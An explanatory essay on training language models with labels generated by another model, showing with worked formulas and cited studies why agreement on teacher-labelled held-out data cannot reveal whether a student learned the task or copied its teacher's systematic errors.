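# Has the model learned the task or its labeller's habits? Testing language models trained on labels generated by another model

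## Training a model on another model's labels

Many language models learn from labels that another language model wrote. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to decide whether product reviews are favourable, but has only unlabelled reviews. Instead of paying people to label them, the developer can use a model that already does the task reasonably well, then train a second model to give the same answers. The labelling model is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from the labels is the *student*. The teacher is often larger and more expensive, but a weak model can also teach a strong one. Machine-learning researchers call the wider family of methods knowledge distillation.

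Developers usually check whether the training worked by holding back some examples, running the student on them, and counting how often its answers are correct. Often the teacher labelled these examples too, so "correct" means only that the student's answer matches the teacher's label. In that case, a high count shows that the student predicts its teacher well on new inputs. The count alone does not show whether the student learned only the task or also learned the teacher's mistakes and habits.

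### The set-up

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Oded (2026) set out to classify 2.7 million Reddit comments about the Israel-Gaza war as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. One trained annotator labelled 1,057 comments by hand, and the teacher, an inexpensive OpenAI model called GPT-4o mini, labelled about 38,000 more. Oded trained the student, a much smaller classifier, mainly on the machine labels, using 80% of the data to fit it and 20% to tune it. The final test used the hand-labelled comments, on which the teacher matched the annotator 87% of the time. The teacher scored 0.88 and the student 0.79 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

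Three functions describe any arrangement of this kind. For an input *x*, here a comment, let *f*(*x*) be the true answer, *g*(*x*) the teacher's label and *h*(*x*) the student's answer. A typical student computes a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) for every possible label *y*, and *h*(*x*) is the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the student's internal weights to make this quantity small over *N* examples:

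loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*g*(*xᵢ*) | *xᵢ*)

The loss falls as the student puts more probability on the teacher's labels. It does not include the true answer *f*. If the teacher labels a hostile comment "friendly", the student's loss falls when the student also labels it "friendly".

In arithmetic, *f* is a plain fact, but in much text labelling it depends on a definition that somebody chose. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this", which may count as toxic in the chat of an online game but not as hate speech, because it targets no protected group. So *f* is best understood as the right answer under the task owner's definition, and human labels are an estimate of it, sometimes a rough one. All of Oded's figures measure consistency with a single person. For the web-document collection *Essential-Web v1.0*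 (2025), six people labelled 1,150 documents in two groups of three, and each of them agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. That is reasonable grounds for using models as labellers, but it does not make *g* equal to *f*. When people's opinions vary, a labeller that always gives the most conventional answer will agree with them more than they agree with each other, even where that answer is wrong.

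Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the student on the training set, then compare versions of it on the validation set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the end, because the version that scored best on the validation set may have done so partly by luck. *Validation-to-test generalisation* is how well the validation score carries over to untouched data from the same source. A fresh test set corrects for the luck, but its labels still come from the same model.

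*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) tests whether a model's internal state predicts the success of its reasoning before the reasoning is complete, and it uses both designs. Its labels record whether each generated solution was correct. For solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o mini labelled the training and validation sets, and paid master's students labelled the test set. The two kinds of label agreed on 90.9% to 94.8% of items, depending on the source of the problems. For solutions by Mistral-7B, GPT-4o mini labelled all three sets. A test score for Llama therefore compares *h* with a human estimate of *f*, while a test score for Mistral compares *h* with *g*. *Knowing Before Saying* recommends caution with the Mistral results for this reason.

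### Where developers use it

Text classification is the simplest use, and it spread because the loss in quality seemed small. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, repeated 14 classification tasks from recent social-science articles and found that classifiers performed about as well with GPT-4's labels as with human ones. Results with weaker teachers are more mixed. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found almost no loss on film reviews. But when classifiers sorted product descriptions into categories, accuracy was 96% with the data set's own labels, 93% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and 66% with labels from a 3-billion-parameter teacher.

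Labels from another model are also widely used to train reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so that the training can favour the better ones. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or an AI judge has marked the preferred one. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) gives the human and the AI judge separate preference functions and focuses on cases where cheap AI labels outnumber human ones. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that, because a mark records which answer was preferred but not why, a reward model can absorb undesirable tendencies from the judgments without anyone being able to see what drives them.

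For assistants and reasoning models, the "label" is a whole text. Developers collect a strong model's replies to many requests and train a smaller model to write similar ones. For reasoning, each training item has a question, an answer and a *trace*, the written working that leads to the answer. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes several public collections of such items, with traces from large models such as DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), and uses them to train students of around 32 billion parameters.

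A newer use is to train models that describe the insides of other models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer plain questions about activations, partly on synthetic conversations and the questions that go with them. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use one model to describe an activation in words and a second to try to rebuild the activation from that description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models begin by training on summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the text before each activation,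 and a penalty later keeps the describing model close to that initial writing style. Here *f* is especially hard to determine. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls descriptions "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody has the true description of the underlying computation to compare them with.

### Label style

*Label style* is whatever is regular and learnable in the teacher's labels but not required by the task. "Regular" excludes random slips. If a teacher mislabels one review in twenty by chance, nothing in the reviews distinguishes the mislabelled ones, so the student finds no pattern to carry over to new reviews. A *systematic error* follows a pattern in the input, which a student can learn as easily as any other. "Not required by the task" excludes features that the developer wants. Brevity, for example, is part of the task if the developer asked for one-sentence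 answers, but it is style if the teacher merely happens to be brief.

One form of label style is a systematic misjudgement. A teacher that relies on surface words will label the review "Wonderful, it broke on the second day" positive because it contains "wonderful". If the teacher does this regularly, its labels contain a usable rule, that words of praise mean a positive review, and the rule is right often enough to be worth learning. Real models make this kind of mistake. In *Commander-GPT* (2025), a study of sarcasm detection, a model prompted to reason step by step classified the tweet "the pa welcome center is hopping today" as not sarcastic. The tweet was a joke about a place that was presumably deserted.

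Better instructions to the teacher remove only some of these errors. Casanova and colleagues tested nine models on five data sets of toxic or hateful comments, each with its own definition of the offence, and improved prompts corrected 34.8% of the initial mistakes. The models' prior notion of toxicity persisted in many of the rest, especially where the model's confidence was high. Different teachers also err in different directions. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three open models label the same tweets for hate speech. Mistral labelled 60.4% of the non-hateful tweets as hateful and missed only 5.1% of the hateful ones. Zephyr mislabelled 23.9% of the non-hateful tweets but missed 31.6% of the hateful ones. Students of these two teachers would learn different boundaries from the same texts, so it makes sense to treat such errors as the labeller's habits and not simply as a sign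 that the tweets were hard.

Another kind of habit is a default, one particular answer that the teacher gives whenever the case is unclear. For example, it might label "Well, it arrived" and every other slightly obscure review "neutral". *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Bengali social-media comments. The labellers had instructions to choose "neutral" for unclear sentiment and "no" for doubtful sarcasm. On a sample of 500 comments, human annotators with the same instructions chose "neutral" 316 times. ChatGPT chose it 446 times, Gemini 460 and Grok 470, but Claude chose it only 173 times. On average, the four models also missed 75% of the comments that people had marked as sarcastic.

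A labeller's default answer can make a student look very good. In the full *MultiSoc-4D* data, 96.4% of the sarcasm labels were "no", and the best students' reported accuracy on sarcasm was about 96%. A program that answered "no" to every comment would have done about as well. Labellers can also fall back on a default without being told to. Kotte gave the three models a plain task instruction for labelling tweets about abortion. Although 67.5% of the tweets were against abortion, the models put only 27.9% to 43.9% in that class, and they put too many of the others under "none".

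When the labels are free text, style also includes wording and format. If a teacher opens every summary with "This article discusses", its student will probably do so too, even if the task doesn't require it. Students also pick up subtler patterns. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students on the outputs of five different teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher from its writing. Overall similarity between the texts was almost useless for this. A simple classifier based on the teachers' characteristic sequences of four parts of speech (a verb, then a determiner, and so on) did much better. It identified the right teacher about 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the data set, compared with 20% for guessing. Students can also copy length. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026)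 notes that students of reasoning models may reproduce long and unnecessary traces. Such habits can be harmless, and a student that picks them up may or may not also pick up its teacher's competence.

### Three questions in one test score

People who report a "test score" for a student may have any of these questions in mind:

- Does *h* match *g* on new data from the same source? The share of unseen examples with *h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) is the *held-out agreement*.
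- Does *g* match *f*? The share with *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) is the teacher's accuracy.
- Does *h* match *f*? The share with *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) is the student's accuracy.

A developer can compute held-out agreement from the teacher's labels alone, which is much of its appeal. Measuring either accuracy requires *independent labels*, which come from people, from a check against the world, or from another labeller whose errors have been shown to differ from the teacher's.

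A student's agreement with its teacher can differ widely from its accuracy. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured both in image classifiers, calling a student's match with its teacher *fidelity* and its performance on unseen data *generalisation*. To get a mediocre teacher, they trained a small network on only 200 handwritten digits, and it reached 84% to 86% accuracy. They then trained an identical network on the teacher's outputs for a very large number of images. The student's accuracy was the same as the teacher's apart from chance variation, but it agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, about 14 points above its accuracy.

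By contrast, the same researchers found that on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, a student with the same architecture as its teacher was more accurate than the teacher as long as the training set was fairly small. When they enlarged the set with artificial images, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell. With a stronger teacher made of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

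Lu and Smith propose, in effect, that the student's expected distance from the truth is roughly the teacher's distance from the truth plus the student's distance from the teacher, with distance measured between probability distributions over the labels. This explains well why more labels from the same teacher stop helping at some point, since they can shrink only the gap between student and teacher. Taken literally, the sum also implies that no student is ever better than its teacher. But some of the CIFAR-100 students were better, at least by accuracy, which can happen because a student that departs from a wrong label may land on the right one.

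Suppose a teacher model classifies product reviews as positive or negative and is right on 85% of them. A student model trained on its labels agrees with the teacher on 92% of held-out reviews. At these rates, out of 1,000 held-out reviews, the teacher mislabels 150 and the student disagrees with the teacher on 80. These figures limit the student's possible accuracy but do not determine it.

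## What agreement on held-out data leaves undetermined

Held-out agreement is an estimate, and it can be too high. If the student agrees with the teacher on 92% of the validation set but only 87% of the test set, something probably inflated the first figure. Comparing the two scores is a sound check for several ordinary problems, but it doesn't show whether the student has learned the teacher's label style.

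### Problems that a gap can expose

The simplest problem is memorisation. A large enough student can store its training examples and their answers without learning anything that carries over to new ones. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained classifiers directly on test items as a sanity check, and the classifiers scored between 98.9% and 100% on those items. Validation examples that slip into the training data raise the validation score in the same way, and an untouched test set exposes the error.

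Duplicates have a similar effect. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-copies in the training set for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 10% of those in CIFAR-100. In review data, a customer might create copies by posting one complaint under four products. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes two related leaks, one where rows from the same person fall on both sides of a split and one where information from a later date enters an earlier stage. Comparing validation and test scores detects such leaks only if the test set is free of them. A random split spreads the copies evenly, so both scores rise by about the same amount and the gap between them stays near zero.

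Luck in choosing a model is easier to put into numbers. Suppose that training produces 50 checkpoints (saved versions of the student), and that each would agree with the teacher on exactly 92% of an unlimited supply of reviews. On 1,000 validation reviews, their scores scatter around 92% with a standard error of

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86 percentage points.

The developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. If the scatter is roughly normal and independent across checkpoints, the highest of 50 scores lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The selected checkpoint's validation score is therefore about 2.25 × 0.86 ≈ 1.9 points too high on average. Its expected score is 93.9% on the validation set and 92% on a fresh test set. With 10,000 validation reviews, the excess would be 0.6 points.

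Real checkpoints usually gain less from luck than this. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that the best score exceeds the best model's true accuracy by the most when all the models are equally good. Checkpoints from one training run also make many of the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the excess would halve, because the scatter that differs between checkpoints would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that this kind of similarity is one reason researchers have overfitted their test sets so little.

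The size of the validation set matters a great deal in practice. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of items. By the end, the score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Fregonara and colleagues studied an ordinary search over training settings, in which they tried 30 configurations per run and, against standard practice, chose the best one on the test set itself. On CIFAR-10 this added only 0.1 to 0.2 points compared with choosing on a validation set, partly because both methods picked the same configuration in almost half the runs. On a small paraphrase-detection task it added 1.0 to 1.6 points.

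Developers may also use one held-out set for months and let each result guide the next attempt. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warned that this can easily lead to overfitting, and gave an algorithm for reusing the set safely. The overfitting is often milder than theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that this is because successful methods can be described briefly, which leaves little room to encode the peculiarities of a validation set. They had an AI research agent develop a model, then passed a 32-token summary of its method to a fresh agent, which largely reproduced the performance without access to the validation set. But when they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at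 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Public leaderboards are more vulnerable to inflated scores. A provider can raise its result on a chatbot leaderboard by entering identical checkpoints and keeping the best score, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Detailed feedback makes the problem worse. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of automated submissions. The attack ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials when the leaderboard released task-by-task results, compared with 49% when it released only new overall records. They do not establish how often this happens in ordinary development.

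A gap between accuracy on an old test set and a new one can have other causes too. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which was too much to be due to chance. Overfitting to the old test images was also an unlikely cause, since it should have lowered accuracy most for the newer, more heavily tuned models. Instead, each point gained on the old set went with a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

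*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) ran a similar test on language models, for which it introduced GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to the public benchmark GSM8K. Accuracy dropped by up to 8% for some models, but little or not at all for the leading models of the time. The cause of the drops cannot be determined from the scores alone. The models may have memorised GSM8K questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists other possibilities: the new problems may be harder in some way that the two sets were not matched on, or the models may have learned GSM8K's surface conventions.

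### Why a learned habit leaves no gap

Learned conventions can cause a gap on GSM1k because other people wrote the new questions. A developer with a teacher model, however, gets a fresh test set by collecting more reviews and running the same teacher on them. This reproduces the labelling procedure more faithfully than any team of annotators could, but it also reproduces the teacher's habits, so a model that has learned those habits may show no gap.

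For a student that the developer has already chosen, the expected score is the same on any clean sample of reviews:

expected validation score = expected test score = P(*h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*))

Agreement with the teacher is measured without reference to the true answer *f*. Suppose that 4% of reviews are sarcastic praise and that the teacher labels all of them positive. One student has learned that words of praise mean a positive review, so it labels them positive too. Another recognises the sarcasm and labels them negative. On the remaining reviews, each student agrees with the teacher 95% of the time, which adds 91.2 percentage points to its overall score. Apart from sampling error, the first student therefore scores 95.2% on both the validation and test sets, and the second scores 91.2% on both. Neither student shows a gap between validation and test scores, and a developer who selects by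 validation score will keep the one that learned the teacher's habit.

More reviews would only measure these two percentages more precisely. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that, in general, success on held-out data means success on more data from the same source and gives no assurance about other sources. For a student model, the source includes the labeller, so the same limit applies to data labelled by anyone else.

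*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own data, where one generator supplied both the training and held-out labels. A model from a different family agreed with the generator on 96.5% of the 1,065 held-out items. On a mixed subset, the trained model's accuracy was 90.2% against the original labels and 89.6% against the second model's. These results are mildly reassuring, but they cannot rule out mistakes that both labelling models make.

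### How far accuracy can range

Agreement does limit the student's accuracy once the developer also knows the teacher's accuracy from independent labels. With two classes, the student is right if it agrees with a correct teacher or disagrees with a wrong one. Let *a* be the teacher's accuracy, *s* the agreement, and *d* the share of reviews on which the teacher is wrong and the student disagrees with it. The teacher's remaining mistakes, a share of 1 − *a* − *d*, are ones that the student repeats. Subtracting them from *s* leaves the share on which the two models agree and are right, *a* + *s* − 1 + *d*. Adding the corrected mistakes *d* gives

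student accuracy = *a* + *s* − 1 + 2*d*.

The share *d* cannot be larger than the teacher's error rate, 1 − *a*, or the disagreement rate, 1 − *s*. It cannot be negative either, and if the two rates add up to more than 1, they must overlap by at least 1 − *a* − *s*. Putting the smallest and largest possible *d* into the formula gives the bounds:

|*a* + *s* − 1| ≤ student accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *s*|

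In the running example, *a* = 0.85 and *s* = 0.92, so the student's accuracy lies between 77% and 93%. Where it lies in that range depends on how many of its 80 disagreements with the labeller per 1,000 reviews occur where the labeller is wrong.

| Disagreements on reviews the teacher got wrong | Teacher's mistakes repeated | New mistakes by the student | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 80 | 77% |
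| 12 | 138 | 68 | 79.4% |
| 40 | 110 | 40 | 85% |
| 80 | 70 | 0 | 93% |

If the disagreements fell at random, about 12 of them would fall on the teacher's mistakes. To be more accurate than its teacher, the student needs more than 40 of them, over half, to fall on those mistakes. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives an example of both extremes, in which a perfect classifier and one with 80% accuracy can both score 90% against labels that are 90% accurate.

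Higher agreement narrows the range towards the teacher's accuracy. At 100% agreement the student makes all the teacher's mistakes and no others, so the two are equally accurate. If the developer has no estimate of *a*, 92% agreement is compatible with any student accuracy from 0 to 100%. With more than two classes the upper bound stays the same, but the lower bound becomes *a* + *s* − 1, or zero if that is negative, because a student's label can differ from a wrong teacher label and still be wrong.

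### Two worlds with the same labels

No analysis of the teacher's labels, however clever, could recover the missing quantity *d*. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains why this holds in general for numerical labels, such as star ratings. Any teacher's label is the truth plus an error, *g* = *f* + *e*. For any function *k* of the input, the labels would be exactly the same if the truth were *f* + *k* and the error were *e* − *k*. With several teachers, adding *k* to the truth and subtracting it from each teacher's error also leaves every label unchanged. A developer therefore cannot tell the two cases apart by collecting more labels, training more students on them or comparing the results in a different way. Li and Cai call this part of their argument elementary.

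Even when all the disputed reviews are of one kind, the student's agreement with the teacher and the teacher's accuracy don't determine the student's accuracy. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 reviews are disputed, and all 80 resemble "Great, it lasted a week", which the teacher labels positive and the student negative. In one case, these are complaints about products that broke. The teacher is wrong on all 80 and on 70 other reviews, where the student repeats its mistakes, so the student is 93% accurate. In the other case, the reviewers are praising batteries that run for a week on one charge. The teacher is right about these 80 but wrong on 150 others, which the student also gets wrong, so the student is 77% accurate. The texts, the teacher's labels, the student's answers and the teacher's 85% accuracy are the same in both cases. Someone who knew what the products were could tell the cases apart,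 but would be supplying independent labels.

Li and Cai go further and show that the ambiguity can reverse a practical decision. Their example uses three fair coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each worth +1 or −1. One teacher gives the label 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and another gives −2*u* + *z* − *v*. In the first world the truth is *u*/2 + *v*, and in the second it is the negative of that. The student can use only *u* and *z*, so from the first teacher it learns 2*u* + *z*. The mean squared errors work out as follows:

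| | First teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|
| First world | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Second world | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The developer should use the first teacher directly in the first world and the student in the second. The best mix of the two teachers' labels also changes, from five eighths of the first teacher to three eighths. Without true labels, no procedure can decide whether the student improves on the first teacher with an error rate below one half in both worlds. The labels are bounded, the teachers differ, and a student trained on true labels would beat both teachers in either world, so the example is not pathological.

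The numerical result is for squared error and a linear student with a fixed training procedure, and Li and Cai ran only synthetic experiments, so it is weak evidence about the size of these effects in language models. The shift argument doesn't require these restrictions because it depends only on the absence of ground truth from the data.

### What extra assumptions can buy

One could reasonably reply that developers usually know more than this. They may have several labellers or know something about how the teachers were made, which can rule out some of the possible worlds.

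Take three labellers and two classes, coded +1 and −1, and assume that whether one labeller is right has no bearing on whether another is. Write *cᵢ* = 2*aᵢ* − 1 for a labeller with accuracy *aᵢ*, and *mᵢⱼ* for the average product of two labellers' answers, which equals twice their agreement rate minus 1. Under the assumption, *mᵢⱼ* = *cᵢcⱼ*, and so

*c*₁ = √(*m*₁₂ × *m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃).

If labellers 1 and 2 agree on 71% of items, 1 and 3 on 67.5%, and 2 and 3 on 65%, the products are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. Without using any true labels, the formula gives *c*₁ = 0.7, an accuracy of 85%, and accuracies of 80% and 75% for the other two. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) presents efficient algorithms of this kind for two-class problems. We must also assume that the labellers are mostly better than chance, since swapping "positive"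 and "negative" in the true labels leaves every agreement rate unchanged.

The method gives wrong estimates when labellers share mistakes, as language models often do. If the true accuracies are still 85%, 80% and 75%, but labellers 1 and 2 share enough errors to agree on 81% of items, the same formula estimates their accuracies at about 93% and 86%. It estimates the accuracy of labeller 3, whose errors are independent, at 71%. The first two estimates are too high because agreement on wrong answers raises them. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) derives this kind of bias and shows that it remains even with unlimited data. A student is also a poor choice as one of the three labellers, because it learned from another of them and so tends to share its mistakes.

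Even unrelated errors may not be enough to choose between students. Training changes the errors, and Li and Cai show that each teacher's errors must also be unrelated to the answers of students trained on the *other* teachers. With at least three teachers that meet this condition, and students whose answers have some correlation with the truth, the teachers' labels determine the best mix of teachers except for one unknown number, which can be estimated from a modest set of true labels. The teachers' labels still do not determine whether the student beats its teacher.

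Logical constraints between tasks can also reveal errors. If a review cannot be both "satisfied" and "wants a refund", a model that assigns both labels has made at least one mistake. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combined such constraints with agreement between classifiers and estimated accuracy to within a few percent on four data sets. But a consistent habit can satisfy every constraint. For example, a teacher model that takes sarcastic praise literally will label the review "satisfied" and not "wants a refund".

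Knowing how the teachers learned can reveal more. Suppose a developer knows that each teacher is the best possible linear fit to the truth from a known list of features. Its labels then reveal exactly the part of the truth that those features can express, and only the part that no teacher's features can express stays hidden. That hidden part can still determine whether a student does better or worse than its teacher. In another example by Li and Cai, the truth is *u* + *v* + 2*z* in one world and *u* + *v* − 2*z* in the other, where *u*, *v* and *z* are coin flips. One teacher can use only *u* and the other only *v*, so they give the same labels in both worlds, and each has a mean squared error of 5. A student whose single feature mixes all three coin flips has an error 1/6 lower than the first teacher's in one world and 2.5 higher in the other.

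Real teachers also follow such rules only approximately, which adds an error that can be large when the rules only weakly constrain the truth. Nobody can write down the rule for a language model, and Li and Cai treat language-model labellers as the case without known structure. They also acknowledge that a developer cannot use unlabelled data to verify either the assumption that the training rules are known or the assumption that the errors are suitably unrelated. But they show that, to choose the best mix of *m* teachers for a linear student, a developer needs true labels to estimate at most *m* − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has.

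## When a student copies its teacher's mistakes and when it corrects them

A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it disagrees with the teacher where the teacher is wrong. Whether it does depends largely on whether the teacher's mistakes are random or systematic.

### Slips average out, but patterns stay

Suppose a teacher labels thousands of short favourable reviews, such as "Works well, very happy", and marks 15% of them negative at random. The student can't predict which reviews are mislabelled, so its loss is smallest when it gives "positive" a probability of 0.85, the share of positive labels, for every review. Since the student's answer is the most probable label, it answers "positive" every time and is right on all of these reviews, while the teacher is right on 85%.

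Correcting these mistakes does not take much data. A student that followed the majority label among similar training reviews would be wrong 15% of the time with one such review, 2.7% with five and 0.3% with eleven.

Now suppose that another teacher labels every sincere review correctly but takes sarcastic praise literally, and that 15% of the reviews are sarcastic praise. This teacher is also right on 85% of reviews, but it labels all the sarcastic ones "positive", and more data only reinforce that pattern. Held-out agreement is misleading here because the second teacher's student can reach 100% by copying every mistake, while the first teacher's student agrees with its teacher on only 85% of new reviews despite always being right.

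Many teachers always give the same label to the same text, so their mistakes are repeatable. Whether a student copies those mistakes depends on whether it can predict them from the input. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this for linear regression. Their teacher learns from a limited number of noisy examples, and the noise leaves small errors spread over many directions in the data. A student trained on the teacher's labels learns the dominant directions first and barely changes along the others, so it filters out much of that noise. The student's remaining error has three parts: a mismatch between the two models' features, the teacher noise that still gets through, and noise from the student's own training. Filtering reduces only the teacher noise. It brings the student closer to what the teacher would have learned from unlimited data, which may still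 be wrong.

### The part of the error that gets through

Li and Cai give an exact formula for a simple kind of student. The labels are numbers, and the student can represent only some functions of the input, such as weighted sums of a fixed list of features. Given unlimited data, least-squares training projects the labels onto these functions, meaning that it selects the function closest to the labels.

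Let *f* be the truth and *g* = *f* + *e* the teacher's labels, with error *e*. Write *Pk* for the part of any function *k* that the student can represent. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the trained student is *Pf* + *Pe*, and its error is *Pe* − (*f* − *Pf*). These two pieces are orthogonal, which means that their mean squares simply add up. With ‖·‖² for the mean square, the two models' mean squared errors, or risks, are:

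student's risk = ‖*f* − *Pf*‖² + ‖*Pe*‖²

teacher's risk = ‖*e* − *Pe*‖² + ‖*Pe*‖²

The first term of the student's risk is a fixed floor, the error it would have even if trained on true labels. The second is the *transmitted error*, the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent and therefore copies. The student has lower risk than its teacher when the part of the teacher's error that it does not copy, ‖*e* − *Pe*‖², is larger than the floor.

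This explains the coin-flip example above, in which the student could use *u* and *z* but not *v*. In the first world, the first teacher's error is 1.5*u* + *z*. The student can represent all of this error, so its risk is the teacher's 3.25 plus a floor of 1 for the missing *v*. In the second world, the error is 2.5*u* + *z* + 2*v*. The student filters out 2*v*, which removes 4 from the risk, and the same floor adds 1, so its risk is 3 lower than the teacher's.

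Two teachers can therefore be equally accurate and produce very different students. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers in two scenarios have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's risk is 3 in one scenario and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the larger component of the error. A floor of 2 and error components of 1 and 4, for instance, would produce these figures. Among simulated teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often real teachers differ this much.

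By this account, extra capacity lowers the floor but can also let the student copy more of the teacher's error, so a more capable student is not automatically safer. A student that could represent every function would have a floor of zero and, given unlimited data, would copy its teacher exactly. Large language models have enough capacity to copy a great deal, so it is not obvious that they should ever improve on the labels they learn from.

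### Strong students with weak teachers

Student models often improve on their teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the founding experiment in this line of research at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. Their models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in the computing power used for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

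For each task, they first trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained a copy of the larger model on true labels, to estimate the best that the student could have done. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

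If the teacher scores 85%, the student 89% and the model trained on true labels 95%, the PGR is 4/10, or 40%. A student that is only as accurate as its teacher has a PGR of zero.

Students beat their teachers in almost every combination of task and model size, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, including sentiment, ethics and commonsense reasoning, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, which required finding the best move, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On reward modelling, here predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, it was usually about 10%.

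One objection is that the larger models may have seen similar questions with human answers during pre-training, so the weak labels only had to bring out an ability they already had. Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves and partly address it with an image classification experiment. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach two classifiers built on DINO models, which are pre-trained without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images, and its students scored 60.7% and 64.2% (PGRs of 58% and 42%). So a student can improve on its teacher without having seen labels for the task in pre-training, at least in image classification.

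### Copying that sets in during training

The same students also copied mistakes. Their agreement with the teacher was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. This is direct evidence of copying, because a student that agreed only when the teacher was right could not agree more often than the teacher was right.

Burns and colleagues also tracked the student's accuracy during training. When the two models were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout. When the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch, a single pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so the drop was not ordinary overfitting, which comes from repeated examples. The student was instead learning a general pattern in its teacher's errors.

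If accuracy peaks early, a developer would like to stop training at the peak. Burns and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a version of the student on the language tasks: keeping the last one, the one that best matches the teacher's labels on validation data, or the one most accurate by true labels. Stopping by true labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping by the teacher's labels.

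The 10-point figure is the loss from choosing a model on teacher-labelled validation data. Both rules choose from the same saved versions of one training run, so the difference comes from the labels used for selection. Validation against the teacher still recovered about 5 of the 15 points, but it cannot detect when copying begins to do harm, because copied errors raise the validation score.

The shortfall is measured in points of PGR, not accuracy. If the model trained on true labels is 10 percentage points more accurate than the teacher, 10 points of PGR equal one percentage point of accuracy. The shortfall may also be slightly overstated, because the true-label rule chose its version using the test labels themselves, and that version's score was probably partly due to luck. Burns and colleagues call this rule "cheating" and use it only for diagnosis.

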